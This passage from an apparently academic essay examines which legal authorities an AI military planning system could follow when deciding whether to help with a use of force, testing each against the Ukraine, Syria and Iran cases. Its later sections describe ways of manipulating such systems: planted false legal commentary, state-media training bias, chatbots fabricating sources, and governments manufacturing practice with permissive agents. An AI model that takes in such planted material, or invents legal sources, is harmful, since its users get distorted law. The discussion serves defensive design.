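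A system that followed the Institut de Droit International would have less guidance. Paragraph 10 specifies how the victim may respond in only two situations, when a state controls the group and when the attack comes from an area outside any state's jurisdiction. It also requires the host state to cooperate with the victim, but does not specify what the victim may do if the host state fails to cooperate.

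The theory concerns where a state may defend itself. It does not make other harms count as armed attacks, so it could not by itself justify the American boat strikes of 2025, for which President Trump invoked it.

Critics dispute the first premise and the conclusion. The African Union's Peace and Security Council declared in a January 2024 common position on cyber operations that only an attack attributable to a state triggers the right of self-defence. France takes a similar view but makes an exception for groups that resemble a state, such as Islamic State when it ruled parts of Syria and Iraq. Brazil argues that a government which fails to stop a group may be breaking international law, but that the victim must seek a remedy by peaceful means because the host state has not attacked anyone.

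Some supporters reply that the victim is using force only *within* the host state, not *against* it. The International Law Association rejects this because bombing a country's territory is a use of force against that country, however small the target. In its view, the strike is lawful only if self-defence justifies it, and "unwilling or unable" is an extra condition of necessity, not a separate right to use force.

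That is the most defensible version of the theory, but it is dangerous in practice because the victim's own government decides whether the host state has done enough. Weak states are the most likely to fail that test, and few people expect anyone to use force against a powerful country for the same failure.

Some scholars would make the right of self-defence wider than this approach does, and others would make it narrower. In *The Use of Force in Self-Defence against Non-State Actors* (2019), by O'Connell, Tams and Tladi, Tams accepts a wider right than the other two. In *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors* (2025), Tsagourias argues that the existing approaches, including this one, often leave states without an effective right to defend themselves, and that an armed attack triggers the right as a matter of fact.

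The number of states that support the "unwilling or unable" theory depends on what counts as support. The International Law Association cites letters to the Security Council from nine governments that invoked Article 51 for operations against Islamic State in Syria, but it cites only four of them, Australia, Canada, Turkey and the United States, for the theory itself. Graham notes that Germany and Belgium relied on the narrower ground that Syria had lost control of the area. In 2016 Elena Chachko and Ashley Deeks counted about ten governments that had expressly endorsed the theory and a handful that had rejected it.

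Opponents such as Olivier Corten point instead to the Non-Aligned Movement, whose 120 members declared in 2016 that Article 51 is restrictive and that states should not reinterpret it. But that declaration was general, and some of those members have themselves attacked armed groups abroad. Most governments have never taken a clear position on the theory. Their silence is weak evidence of acceptance, because a small country may have many reasons not to protest American air strikes in Syria. On this evidence, the theory has powerful supporters but has not yet become a general rule.

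### Refusing only what every panel condemns

Designers who don't want to choose among the texts could have the system refuse only what every text condemns. Such refusals would be hard to dismiss as one panel's eccentric opinion.

This consensus rule has to count only the texts that address the question at hand. Otherwise it would bar almost nothing. Bethlehem wrote only about armed groups and the Tallinn experts only about cyber operations, so neither text condemns even an ordinary invasion. Limited to the relevant texts, the rule would bar a strike like Israel's on an Iraqi reactor in 1981, because Wilmshurst, the Institut de Droit International (paragraph 6) and Graham (Rule 35) all reject force against a threat that is not yet imminent, and the International Law Association found very little support for it. The rule would also bar a raid meant only to punish an attack that had ended.

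But the system would help with most of the operations that governments argue about. It would help destroy the half-fuelled missiles, because Wilmshurst probably allows that strike. It would help bomb the militia's camp, because five of the six texts accept the "unwilling or unable" test in some form and the sixth, the Institut's resolution, does not reject it.

It would probably help with hostage rescues too. Graham allows a state to rescue nationals who face death or serious injury because of their nationality, if the host state is causing the danger or cannot or will not end it. The International Law Association requires an armed attack, but thinks this is easier to establish when the attackers single out one nationality, as the hijackers at Entebbe in Uganda did with Israelis in 1976. Both texts would still exclude an occupation that continued after the hostages were safe.

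A system that needed unanimous condemnation from the experts before refusing to help would do worst on humanitarian intervention. Graham finds very little state practice in favour of it, but Wilmshurst set the question aside. The members of the Institut de Droit International were divided and left it open, and the International Law Association describes it as controversial. The system would therefore help to plan another Kosovo campaign, even though the experts had mostly declined to answer the question.

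The consensus rule also gets weaker with every text that designers add, because each new text can remove refusals but never create one. A government that wanted more help from its system could ask designers to add a permissive text. The opposite rule, refusing whatever any text condemns, would let a single strict panel block a lawful defence.

Consensus works better as a minimum. The system would refuse any operation that is unlawful under all the relevant texts, however heavily the government weighted false refusals. Where the experts disagree, their reasons would help to set p, the probability that the operation is unlawful, and the decision would again depend on how serious each of the two mistakes would be. Where the texts don't address a question, the system should look to another authority.

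### Who chose the experts?

No government elected these experts, and no state has agreed to obey them. They also come from a narrow range of countries. Graham's group had nobody from Africa or Latin America, and nobody from Asia except Dinstein. The International Law Association's committee was broader, with members from Brazil, Japan, South Korea and Russia, but it had seven Britons, five Americans and nobody from Africa, China or India. Article 38 refers to writers "of the various nations", which is hard to reconcile with a panel drawn almost entirely from America's allies.

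The choice of panel members may have affected the rules. Rule 34 notes only that some state practice supports a right of self-defence against imminent attack and that the meaning of "imminent" is disputed. Rule 37 recognises, without qualification, a right of self-defence against armed groups, and the African Union's opposite view appears in a footnote. A panel with several African members might have worded Rule 37 as cautiously as Rule 34. A planning system that read only the numbered rules would miss this disagreement, so it also needs the commentaries and footnotes.

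Some of the same experts also worked on more than one of the six texts, so the texts are not six independent opinions. Bethlehem and Sir Michael Wood, then the Foreign Office's legal adviser, both took part in the Chatham House study. Wood later chaired the International Law Association's committee, on which Elizabeth Wilmshurst also sat. Two members of Graham's group, Eric Myjer and Tom Ruys, had served on that committee. The Court warned in *Oil Platforms* that many reports may come from one source, and the same warning applies to experts who sit on one another's panels.

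Government lawyers can become part of the outside authority. After Bethlehem left office, the American, British and Australian governments endorsed the Bethlehem Principles, and Graham then cited those endorsements as state practice on imminence. A British system that followed these principles would be applying something very close to a national interpretation, because a former British government lawyer wrote them and the current government approves of them.

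Still, an expert's nationality is a poor guide to their opinions. Mary Ellen O'Connell, an American member of the association's committee, has long criticized the American view of self-defence. Elizabeth Wilmshurst resigned from the British Foreign Office in 2003 because she thought the invasion of Iraq unlawful. In *Revisiting the Right of Self-Defence against Non-State Armed Entities*, Lobo de Souza, who teaches at a Brazilian university, found general recognition of a right to self-defence against such groups, although the Brazilian government rejects that right.

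Restatements also have practical advantages over the other authorities. They are available before an operation begins, and they cover questions that the Court and the Security Council have avoided. Their evidence is public, so critics can check it, whereas the opinion on the boat strikes is classified. Graham marks points on which the experts could not agree, including the legal basis for rescuing nationals and whether a state may rescue those who are also citizens of the country they are in. A planning system could use these notes to identify questions on which it should not be confident.

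Whoever chooses the text has a great deal of power. Choosing Wilmshurst's principles allows the system to help bomb militias in countries that cannot control them, while the Institut's resolution leaves that question open. A government could also commission its own panel, and would have little trouble finding qualified lawyers who shared its views.

Designers can limit this power by accepting only texts that existed before the government ordered the system, and by rejecting any text whose final drafters came mainly from that government's country. A system built for Germany could then use Graham's manual, but one built for the United States could not, because three of the manual's five final drafters were American. The manual would be excluded even though it sets a higher threshold for an armed attack than the American view does, because a system meant to restrain the American government needs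 rules that were not written mostly by American lawyers.

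## The same cases judged under each authority

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the American-led strikes on Islamic State in Syria from 2014, and the American and Israeli attack on Iran in 2026 show how differently an AI system would have behaved under each authority. The attacking governments claimed self-defence in all three cases, but some of the claims are much stronger than others.

### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

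Russia massed about 130,000 troops on Ukraine's borders and invaded on 24 February 2022. It reported the invasion to the UN the same day in the Russian Federation's *Letter dated 24 February 2022 from the Permanent Representative* (2022), which forwarded a speech by President Vladimir Putin. Putin said that NATO's expansion threatened Russia's existence, that Ukraine was a permanent threat, and that two breakaway "republics" in eastern Ukraine had asked for help. He also accused Ukraine of genocide there. Two weeks later the Russian Federation (2022) told the International Court of Justice that its legal basis was Article 51 and customary international law, and that genocide was only part of the "general humanitarian environment". This position helped Russia because Ukraine had brought its case under the Genocide Convention.

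Green, Henderson and Ruys (2022), in *Russia’s attack on Ukraine and the jus ad bellum*, rejected each of Russia's claims. Putin had described NATO as a danger that would grow over decades, which is not an imminent attack. Nobody had produced credible evidence that Ukraine was about to attack its far stronger neighbour. Russia could not plausibly be rescuing its nationals, since it had handed out some 720,000 fast-track passports in eastern Ukraine since 2019 and was now attacking the whole country. Recognizing the two republics as states also could not turn years of fighting inside Ukraine into an armed attack on them.

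On 9 March Russia published what it said were secret Ukrainian plans for an offensive that month. As Green and colleagues point out, Russia claimed to have found these documents during the invasion they were supposed to justify. A planning system should judge a request on the evidence that exists when the officer makes it.

### The strikes on Islamic State in Syria

On 23 September 2014 the United States told the Security Council that it had begun bombing Islamic State in Syria. It said it was defending Iraq, which had asked for help, and that Syria was unwilling or unable to stop the group. It also struck an al-Qaeda cell called the Khorasan Group, citing threats to the United States and its allies.

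Corten's *The ‘Unwilling or Unable’ Test* (2016) finds several weaknesses in this justification. Syria was itself fighting Islamic State and had called on other states to help, but Washington never asked for Syria's consent. Iraq's letters described attacks from eastern Syria without mentioning Article 51. The Arab members of the coalition never reported their strikes to the Council as self-defence. However, Syria did not formally protest against the American-led strikes for about a year.

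A government's interpretation of the law can change quickly, as Canada's did. On 6 October 2014 its foreign minister told the House of Commons, "We do not have any legal authorization in Syria". In March 2015 Canada sent the Council a letter adopting the American position, though Corten notes that no new authorization had appeared in between. An AI system that followed the Canadian government's interpretation would have refused to plan a strike in Syria in October but helped with the same strike in March.

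### Resolution 2249

The Security Council did not address the campaign directly until 20 November 2015, a week after Islamic State's attacks in Paris. In paragraph 5 of resolution 2249, it "calls upon" states with the capacity to do so to "take all necessary measures" against Islamic State on the territory the group held in Syria and Iraq. The measures had to comply with international law, "in particular with the United Nations Charter".

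Resolution 2249 uses the phrase "all necessary measures" but omits the rest of the Council's usual formula for authorizing force, which is a reference to Chapter VII and an authorizing verb. The omission was deliberate, according to Security Council Report's *Adoption of a Resolution on Counter-Terrorism* (2015). At least two members worried that others could read the French draft as a blanket authorization to intervene in Syria without its consent. France replied that the draft was not a Chapter VII resolution and made a call rather than a demand. Russia insisted on adding a reference to the Charter, which most members took to cover both self-defence and state sovereignty.

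Governments could still read the resolution as permission. In December 2015, an answer in the Irish parliament said it "grants authority for States" to take the necessary measures (Oireachtas, 2015). In Britain's debate over joining the strikes, Prime Minister David Cameron relied on self-defence but also quoted the phrase "all necessary measures". Lawfare observed that both sides could find the arguments they needed in the text.

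The Irish reading is hard to defend, because a call to do whatever is necessary in compliance with the Charter does not permit anything the Charter would otherwise forbid. But a planning system that searched for "all necessary measures" would have found the phrase in a genuine, unanimous resolution and concluded that it had permission. A system that also required Chapter VII and an authorizing verb would have kept looking for another legal basis.

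### The attack on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Two days earlier, American and Iranian negotiators had finished a round of nuclear talks in Geneva and agreed to continue, according to *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, an opinion article from the Center for International Policy. The United States sent its legal justification to the Security Council ten days after the attack began, in the U.S. Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026). The United States claimed to be defending itself and Israel, and said diplomacy had failed because Iran would not negotiate in good faith. It argued that any judgment of how imminent the threat was had to consider Iran's "decades of consistently malign foreign and domestic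 conduct", beginning with the seizure of the American embassy in 1979. Israel also sent the Council a self-defence letter, according to Meletis's *The attack on Iran at the UN* (2026).

The letter's most ambitious claim is that the attack was the latest stage of an "ongoing international armed conflict" that the United States had reported in June 2025. If that conflict had never stopped, the United States would not need a new armed attack to justify more bombing. The State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, repeated the argument in the spring, according to The Algemeiner's *US Legal Adviser Says Iran War Justified by Tehran’s ‘Aggression’ Over Decades* (2026).

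Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), by a lawyer who once helped to draft such letters, answers that a cease-fire had ended the fighting in June 2025, and that an existing armed conflict determines which rules soldiers must follow, not whether a state may launch a new attack. The second objection is very strong because Russia had been in an armed conflict with Ukraine since 2014, so the American argument would have helped to excuse the invasion of 2022.

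The other claims are also weak. The letter names no Iranian attack on Israel that triggered the right of collective self-defence, and it does not explain why attacks by Hamas or the Houthis legally count as Iran's own. On 17 March the director of the US National Counterterrorism Center resigned, writing that Iran had posed "no imminent threat to our nation".

Allied governments reacted in different ways. Spain, and at first Britain, restricted military cooperation to avoid complicity in a war they considered illegal. Australia's prime minister supported the strikes as a way to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. France, Germany and Britain jointly called on Iran to negotiate and avoided calling the attack unlawful.

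### What an AI system would have done

Suppose Russia had a planning system in the first case and the United States had one in the other two. Suppose also that each system has accurate intelligence, refuses whatever the Security Council, the General Assembly or a regional organization has condemned, and applies the Court's judgments and the expert restatements as rules. The words in brackets are the system's answers on the first day and a month later.

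| Source of the legal view | Ukraine (24 February 2022) | Syria (23 September 2014) | Iran (28 February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National interpretation | Self-defence, reported on the first day (help, help) | Self-defence, reported on 23 September (help, help) | Self-defence, reported on 10 March (help, help) |
| Security Council | Russia vetoed a draft on 25 February (help, help) | No condemnation; resolution 2249 on 20 November 2015 (help, help) | Condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbours on 11 March, but not the attack on Iran (help, help) |
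| General Assembly | Condemned the invasion on 2 March (help, refuse) | Reaffirmed Syria's sovereignty on 18 December 2014 without condemning the strikes (help, help) | Apparently no vote on the attack (help, help) |
| Regional organization | Council of Europe suspended Russia on 25 February (help, refuse) | Arab League did not condemn the strikes, and several members joined them (help, help) | Gulf Cooperation Council members protested on 28 February about Iran's attacks on them (help, help) |
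| International Court of Justice | Rules from 1986 and 2005; order to stop on 16 March (refuse, refuse) | Question left open in 2004 and 2005 (depends on the weights) | Rules from 1986, 2003 and 2005 (refuse, refuse) |
| Expert restatements | Rules from 2005 and 2007; Institut de Droit International condemned the invasion on 10 March (refuse, refuse) | Wilmshurst's principles of 2005 probably allow the strikes; the Institut's resolution of 2007 leaves the question open (help, help) | Both texts reject force against a threat that is not imminent (refuse, refuse) |

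The regional entry for Iran is based on one letter, and designers who chose a different organization might have got a different answer. If the system had needed the Security Council's permission, it would have refused in all three cases on both dates.

Only the rules could have stopped anything on the first day, because they already existed. A system that had them wouldn't have needed to wait for expert bodies to respond, though these can also react quickly. Green and colleagues list statements on Ukraine from the European Society of International Law on the day of the invasion and from the International Law Association a week later.

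The Court's rules on arming militias and on the burden of proof both count against the attack on Iran. So does its 2005 judgment on Uganda, which Green and colleagues note ruled out force for "essentially preventative" security needs. The system could also have checked necessity without secret intelligence, because Oman's mediators had announced that technical talks would continue the following week. But if officers had told the system that an Iranian missile launch was imminent, it might have helped with the attack under Wilmshurst's principles.

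Syria was the only case in which the rules left real doubt, because the Court had left open a question that most of the experts had answered. The political bodies did not contradict the rules on Iran, because they had given no view on the original attack. The Assembly was still addressing war elsewhere. *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session* (Gaston 2026) records that it called for an "immediate, full and unconditional ceasefire" in Ukraine on the fourth anniversary of the invasion, days before the attack on Iran.

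By the end of March 2026, an American officer could have made a better request. In *Resolution 2817 (2026)*, the UN Security Council found that Iran's missile and drone attacks on the Gulf states and Jordan broke international law, and affirmed the right of individual or collective self-defence against them. If Kuwait had asked for help, an AI system could have agreed to plan a strike on launchers firing at Kuwait while refusing to help with the rest of the campaign.

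### Combining authorities

No single authority did well in every case, so designers may want to combine several. Suppose three authorities each condemn 20% of lawful operations and fail to condemn 20% of unlawful ones. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so an error by one doesn't change the chance of an error by another.

If the system refuses whenever any of the three authorities condemns an operation, it helps with a lawful one only when all three clear it. The probability of that is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so it wrongly refuses 48.8% of lawful operations. It helps with an unlawful one only when all three fail to condemn it, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%. If it refuses only when all three condemn an operation, the two error rates swap. If it refuses when at least two do, both error rates are 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.008 = 10.4%, about half the 20% rate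 of one authority alone.

The best rule depends on how bad each kind of mistake is and what share of requests are lawful. If half are lawful, refusing after a single condemnation is better than the two-out-of-three rule only when complying with an unlawful request is more than four times as bad as refusing a lawful one. If four in five are lawful, complying must be more than sixteen times as bad, because the stricter rule then blocks many more lawful operations for each unlawful one it catches.

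Real authorities are not independent of one another. The Assembly and the Security Council elect the Court's judges, the expert panels cite the Court and share members, and all of them may rely on the same mistaken reports about who fired first. The next table shows the results if the three authorities share one opinion half the time, and if they always do. Each cell gives false refusals, then false compliance.

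| The system refuses if | Independent | One shared opinion half the time | Always one shared opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one condemns | 48.8%, 0.8% | 34.4%, 10.4% | 20%, 20% |
| At least two condemn | 10.4%, 10.4% | 15.2%, 15.2% | 20%, 20% |
| All three condemn | 0.8%, 48.8% | 10.4%, 34.4% | 20%, 20% |

When the authorities' opinions are partly shared, false compliance under the strictest rule is thirteen times as common as it would be if their opinions were independent. If the authorities always agree, using three of them is no better than using one.

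The errors also depend on which government runs the AI, because a permanent member of the Security Council can veto its own condemnation. Suppose one of the three authorities never condemns the deploying government, while the other two still err independently 20% of the time. Under the two-out-of-three rule, the system then refuses only if both of the others condemn an operation, so false compliance rises from 10.4% to 36%. If all three must condemn, the system never refuses.

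Designers can avoid this by leaving out any authority that has given no answer and counting closely related texts as one. But this often leaves very few votes. On the first day of the attack on Iran, an answer was available only from the Court's rules and the expert restatements, and the restatements draw heavily on the Court.

### A fixed order of precedence

The alternative is to consult the authorities in a set order and stop at the first clear answer. A sensible order would start with binding Security Council decisions, which alone can make otherwise unlawful force lawful, followed by the Court's settled rules, Assembly condemnations, and expert restatements. The Assembly ranks below the Court because its votes are evidence of the law and cannot change it. Regional organizations would matter only when a government relied on a member's consent or request for help.

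Under this order, the system would have refused on the first day to help invade Ukraine or attack Iran, because the Council had made no decision and the Court's rules were clear enough. For Syria, it would have gone down the order to the restatements and probably helped. Resolution 2249 would not have changed that answer, since it authorized nothing.

Ranking the authorities requires no invented error rates, and officers can know in advance which text will decide a case. But one mistake by a high-ranked authority settles the outcome. If the top authority errs 20% of the time, so will judgments that follow it, whereas a majority vote among three independent authorities with that error rate would err about half as often. The lost accuracy is mostly theoretical, because three independent authorities will rarely all have answered by the first day.

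A bigger danger is that government lawyers will concentrate on the top of the list. If they persuade the system that resolution 2249 is an authorization, or that an old authorization for Iraq is still in force, it will never reach the Court's rules. So the system should check a claim of Council permission more strictly than any other and, if the claim fails, continue down the list as if there were no resolution.

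## Law that changes after the AI has been built

Ranking the authorities settles which text an AI system consults first, but the law can change after engineers install the texts. A system tied to a fixed text or a fixed set of rulings will keep applying the old law, perhaps for years. This frozen-law problem causes false refusals when the law has become more permissive and false compliance when it has become stricter.

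### How the Charter changes without an amendment

Governments rarely amend the UN Charter, because any permanent member of the Security Council can block an amendment. More often they change how they apply the Charter. Under Article 31(3)(b) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must take account of later practice that shows the parties agree on what the treaty means.

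The Security Council veto is a good example. Article 27 of the UN Charter requires most Council decisions to have nine votes, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". A permanent member that abstains has not obviously concurred. In 1970 two of them abstained when the Council asked the International Court of Justice about South Africa's presence in Namibia, and South Africa argued that this made the request invalid. The Court rejected this argument in its *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971*. It reasoned that the Council's members had long treated abstention as no obstacle to a resolution, including after states amended Article 27 in 1965, and that UN members had generally accepted this practice.

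A system that applied only the words of Article 27 would have wrongly treated the authorizations of force against Iraq in 1990 and in Libya in 2011 as void, because permanent members abstained on both.

The UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019) contains the International Law Commission's conclusions on when states' later practice changes how a treaty is read. The parties must share an understanding of the treaty that they know about and accept. They need not all act on it, and silence can count as acceptance, as it can for custom. The Commission's commentary of the same title (2018) gives an example from the war in Afghanistan. A treaty provides that medical vehicles "shall" display the red cross or an equivalent emblem, but Germany and several allies covered the emblem on theirs because attackers were aiming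 at marked vehicles. The Commission thinks this practice may confirm that states have some discretion in exceptional circumstances. An AI system that could not update its reading of the law might have treated the emblem as mandatory.

Lawyers disagree about how far practice can change a treaty. The Commission presumes that states mean to interpret a treaty, not to amend it, and finds no general recognition that practice alone can amend one. *Modification of Treaties by Subsequent Practice* (Buga, 2018) argues that practice can move so far from the text that it in effect modifies the treaty. *Treaty-text Loyalists' Burden with Subsequent State Practice* (Chigara, 2021) describes an opposing camp that rejects such modification. A planning system should at least require much stronger evidence for a reading that contradicts the text than for one that chooses between two possible meanings.

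The attacks of 11 September 2001 may have changed the law on armed groups. The Taliban government of Afghanistan had sheltered al-Qaeda, but nobody had shown that it sent the hijackers, which the Court's Nicaragua judgment would have required. Even so, the Security Council affirmed the right of self-defence the next day, NATO invoked its collective-defence clause for the first time, and few governments objected when the United States began bombing Afghanistan that October. Many lawyers concluded that an armed group can commit an armed attack without state involvement. Others think the reaction was too exceptional, and the Taliban too closely involved, to establish a general rule.

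A system built in 2000 on the Court's rulings would probably have refused to help with that campaign. Regular updates with new rulings would not have settled the matter, because the Court left the question open in 2004 and 2005. An authority's rulings can fall behind the law, so keeping a system up to date with them is not always enough.

### When a breach becomes the rule

A system that follows new practice too quickly may also treat a violation as a new rule. In the Nicaragua judgment, the Court accepted that a state's reliance on a new right could help to change customary law if other states shared its view in principle. But the first state to act on a new theory is usually breaking the law as it stands, and nobody can be sure at the time whether its action is an ordinary violation or the start of a new rule.

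An American AI system that updated its view of customary international law every month by counting recent incidents would, by December 2025, have counted a series of boat strikes on suspected smugglers, each with an official legal justification. It might have concluded that the law was moving towards permitting such attacks, although one government had carried out and justified all of them. By breaking the law, the United States would in effect have changed the law that its own AI applied.

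If an AI system counted its own government's conduct as evidence of what the law allows, that government could get help with almost anything by doing it often enough. Designers can prevent this by excluding that government's conduct from the evidence and by counting how many states follow a practice instead of how often it occurs. A real change in the law will still show up in what other governments do and accept. The safeguard is worthwhile even though the system will learn of the change later than its own government's lawyers do and may wrongly refuse some lawful operations in the meantime.

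### Five ways to update the law

Suppose a neighbour's military intelligence agency uses malware to wipe the records of a country's three largest banks, including the backups. Nobody is hurt and no equipment breaks, but millions of people cannot buy food, and the malware destroys another bank's records every night. The government asks its planning system for a missile strike on the building where the hackers work. The evidence against them is clear, and technical defences and warnings have failed. The main doubt is whether destroying data can be an armed attack.

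No international court has ruled on whether a cyber operation that causes only economic damage can count as an armed attack. The experts behind the Tallinn Manual on cyber operations disagreed about one example, an operation that crashes a major stock exchange. Governments have begun to take positions, and France stated in 2019 that considerable economic damage could make a cyberattack an armed attack. The law may well become clearer within the working life of a system built today.

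The table compares five designs. The five approving governments and the 90-day wait are invented for illustration.

| Design | Who can change the AI's law | How fast | Who can block a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | Nobody, unless the government replaces the system | Only on replacement | The deploying government, by keeping the old system |
| Live link to an authority | The authority | Hours for the Security Council, months or years for the Court | A permanent member in the Council; a majority of judges at the Court |
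| Dated versions | Any four of five approving governments | 90 days after approval | Any two of the five |
| Expiry dates | Whoever must renew the rules | On a date known in advance | Whoever can renew the old rule |
| Purpose-built tribunal | A majority of its judges | Months, but possibly before any crisis | States that refuse to fill its vacant seats |

With a **fixed text**, the system applies Article 51 and the Court's test of "scale and effects" to the bank attack. Suppose it estimates a 0.7 probability that the strike is unlawful. If wrongly striking and wrongly refusing are equally bad, it refuses. It would still refuse ten years later, even if nearly every government had by then accepted that such attacks trigger self-defence. The advantage is that nobody can rewrite the rules during a crisis, and other governments can inspect them beforehand.

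With a **live link**, the system looks up what the authority currently holds. Kolt and colleagues suggest regularly updated legal databases that a system can search while it works, mainly so that it can tell which country's law applies. If the Security Council resolved tonight that the bank attack justified self-defence, the system could help tomorrow. But no such resolution would pass if the neighbour had an ally with a veto. The Court would take much longer. It gave its Namibia opinion almost eleven months after the Council asked for it in July 1970. Hackers who can destroy a bank's backups may also be able to cut the link or use it to send the system a forged resolution, so the system needs a verified copy to fall back on.

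With **dated versions**, several governments approve each numbered edition of the rules, and a change takes effect only after a waiting period. No government can then loosen the rules for a strike it wants next week. If five governments vote, requiring all of them to agree would block too many sound updates. If each independently approves a sound update 90% of the time, unanimity lets through only 59% of them, while a four-out-of-five rule lets through 92%. If each approves a bad update 20% of the time, the four-out-of-five rule lets through fewer than 1% of bad updates. Five close allies would do worse, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

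Five governments cannot reinterpret the Charter for everyone else. According to the Commission, an agreement among only some parties to a treaty is supplementary evidence of its meaning, so the editions should record the law, not try to make it. The editions could still cover the bank attack before it happened, because the editors could study governments' published positions without waiting for a court case. Without that earlier work, a new edition would come 90 days too late.

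**Expiry dates** force someone to review old rules. An end date on the 1990 authorization against Iraq could have prevented the 2003 dispute over it. But designers must decide what happens when a rule lapses. If the system then helps with anything the rule used to forbid, a government can remove a restraint by blocking its renewal. It is safer for the system to keep the old rule but treat it as weaker evidence. No existing rule covers the bank attack, so the designers could instead list data-only attacks as an open question and set a date by which the approving governments must address it.

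### A tribunal for cases that have not happened

The fifth design would help most in the bank attack case. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest in *Treaty-Following AI* that states could create a special tribunal to interpret a treaty for their AI agents. The tribunal could rule after an incident or work through hypothetical cases beforehand, which they call "jurisprudential red teaming". Agents could then reason from its decisions.

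For example, the judges might consider an attack that wipes bank records for two days until backups restore them, one that stops payments for a month, and one that leaves hospitals unable to buy medicine. Suppose they hold that only the last two are armed attacks. The real attack has so far stopped payments for four days, but the backups are gone and more banks are failing, so the system can reasonably compare it with the month-long case. Its estimate of p might fall from 0.7 to 0.3, and the system would then help with the proposed strike if the strike was also proportionate.

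Publishing these rulings would show attackers how much damage they could do without giving the victim a right to strike back. Keeping them secret would prevent other governments from checking which law the system follows. Publication is probably better, provided the judges also decide when repeated smaller attacks add up to an armed attack, so that attackers can't avoid retaliation by spreading the damage over many small attacks.

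The tribunal would also need protection from the states that created it. Maas and Olasunkanmi point to the World Trade Organization. Its treaty reserved authoritative interpretation for member states, but its panels and Appellate Body came to do much of the interpreting. The United States blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, objecting that it had exceeded its powers. Since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals. A tribunal for AI systems could fail in the same way, so its existing rulings should stay in force even if it has no judges.

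Maas and Olasunkanmi think such a tribunal would suit new treaties better than old ones that already have interpreters. The Charter already has two, the Council and the Court. A few states could agree that their own systems will follow a new tribunal's rulings, but those rulings would not bind other states. The General Assembly could instead ask the Court for an advisory opinion on a set of hypothetical cyberattacks. No state can veto such a request. The Assembly obtained the 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons this way, although the Court left the hardest question unanswered.

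A combination would work better than any one design. The AI needs a live link to Council decisions, because an authorization may matter the day after it is adopted. General rules, such as the definition of an armed attack, should change only through dated versions. The editors of those versions could draw on advisory opinions or a tribunal's rulings, and expiry dates would force them to return to questions they had avoided.

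### False sources and planted law

An update helps only if the new material is genuine and the model interprets it correctly. In *Large Language Models and International Law*, Deeks and Hollis (2025) asked ChatGPT which states had objected to Peru's claim to a territorial sea of 200 nautical miles. Its answer included Australia, among others. The sources it provided showed only that Australia claimed 12 miles for itself, and its answer when pressed was that it had no evidence of an objection. In customary law, an invented objection can make an accepted rule look disputed.

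Deeks and Hollis also suspect that a model's answers depend more on how much text supports a view than on who wrote it. If they are right, and officials come to rely on models, governments will have a reason to fill the internet with their preferred version of the law.

Research on political questions suggests the danger is real. Tech Policy Press' *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* describes a study of 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. Where the state controlled the media more tightly, models questioned in the country's language described the government more favourably. The researchers think this is a side effect of how companies train models, not deliberate manipulation. But Maas and Olasunkanmi cite studies from 2025 which found that the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, was publishing up to 10,000 articles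 a day, probably to influence chatbots. They also cite tests in which leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33% of the time.

These campaigns have mostly been about politics, but the law on the use of force could be an easy target because it has so few authoritative sources. In an afternoon, a network that size could publish thousands of false commentaries on the Court's few judgments.

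Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents could rely only on authenticated records of state practice. Governments might sign their legal statements digitally and deposit them in a register that several states maintain. A planning system would then ignore a forged letter, even if many websites had copied it. But authentication shows only who made a statement, not whether it is honest or correct. A large foreign ministry can also file hundreds of genuine statements while a small one files none, which is another reason to count each state once.

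A register also does not correct a bias the model acquired in training, which may affect how it interprets a genuine document. Foreign propaganda could cause such a bias, and so could the private interests of AI companies, which Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) argue shape how models interpret language. To check for bias, testers could put the same legal question to the system in Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish, the five languages in which the Charter is equally authentic. If the answers differ, something other than the law is probably affecting them.

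### Could the AI's own conduct change the law?

If a state's practice can change the law, the decisions of its AI agents might change it too. Maas and Olasunkanmi estimate that one agent could make tens or hundreds of thousands of recorded decisions a year. They suggest that these decisions could become a detailed record of how states apply a treaty, which would be hard to drown out with propaganda.

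The agents' decisions would first have to count as conduct of the state, because under the International Law Commission's conclusions, later practice can include anything a party does in applying a treaty, but not the conduct of outsiders. Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that an agent's actions count as actions of the government that runs it, because the agent depends on that government's computers and the government can stop it at any time. However, the Commission's older commentary on state responsibility requires an act of the state to involve "some action or omission by a human being or group". An official who deploys an agent and gives it instructions may satisfy that requirement.

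It is harder to show that the decisions reflect what the state believes the law to be. The International Law Commission discusses a dispute between Botswana and Namibia over an island in the Chobe River that members of the Masubia tribe had used for years. The International Court of Justice would count this use as practice under the boundary treaty only if it was linked to the local authorities' belief about where the border ran, and if the authorities on the other side knew and accepted this. By analogy, an agent's refusal to plan a strike is weak evidence of its government's legal view if the officials involved thought the software was wrong. A refusal inside a classified system is even weaker evidence, because other states cannot accept a practice they don't know about.

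Counting every decision as practice would also let a government manufacture evidence that the law had changed. It could run a thousand permissive agents, record millions of approvals, and have the same agents cite them. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that a new treaty might direct agents to rely mainly on one another's practice, so that their interpretations converge. That could work among a few states with similar systems, if people regularly checked the results. It would work badly for the Charter, because most of its 193 parties would have no such agents and so no say in how it was interpreted.

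A planning system should therefore ignore AI agents' decisions unless a government publicly adopts the legal view behind them. If the Netherlands announced that its systems had refused to plan strikes in response to data-only attacks, and that it agreed with the refusals, other governments could answer. The announcement would count as the position of one state, however many refusals it covered.

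## Recognizing new theories of self-defence and sending them to human reviewers

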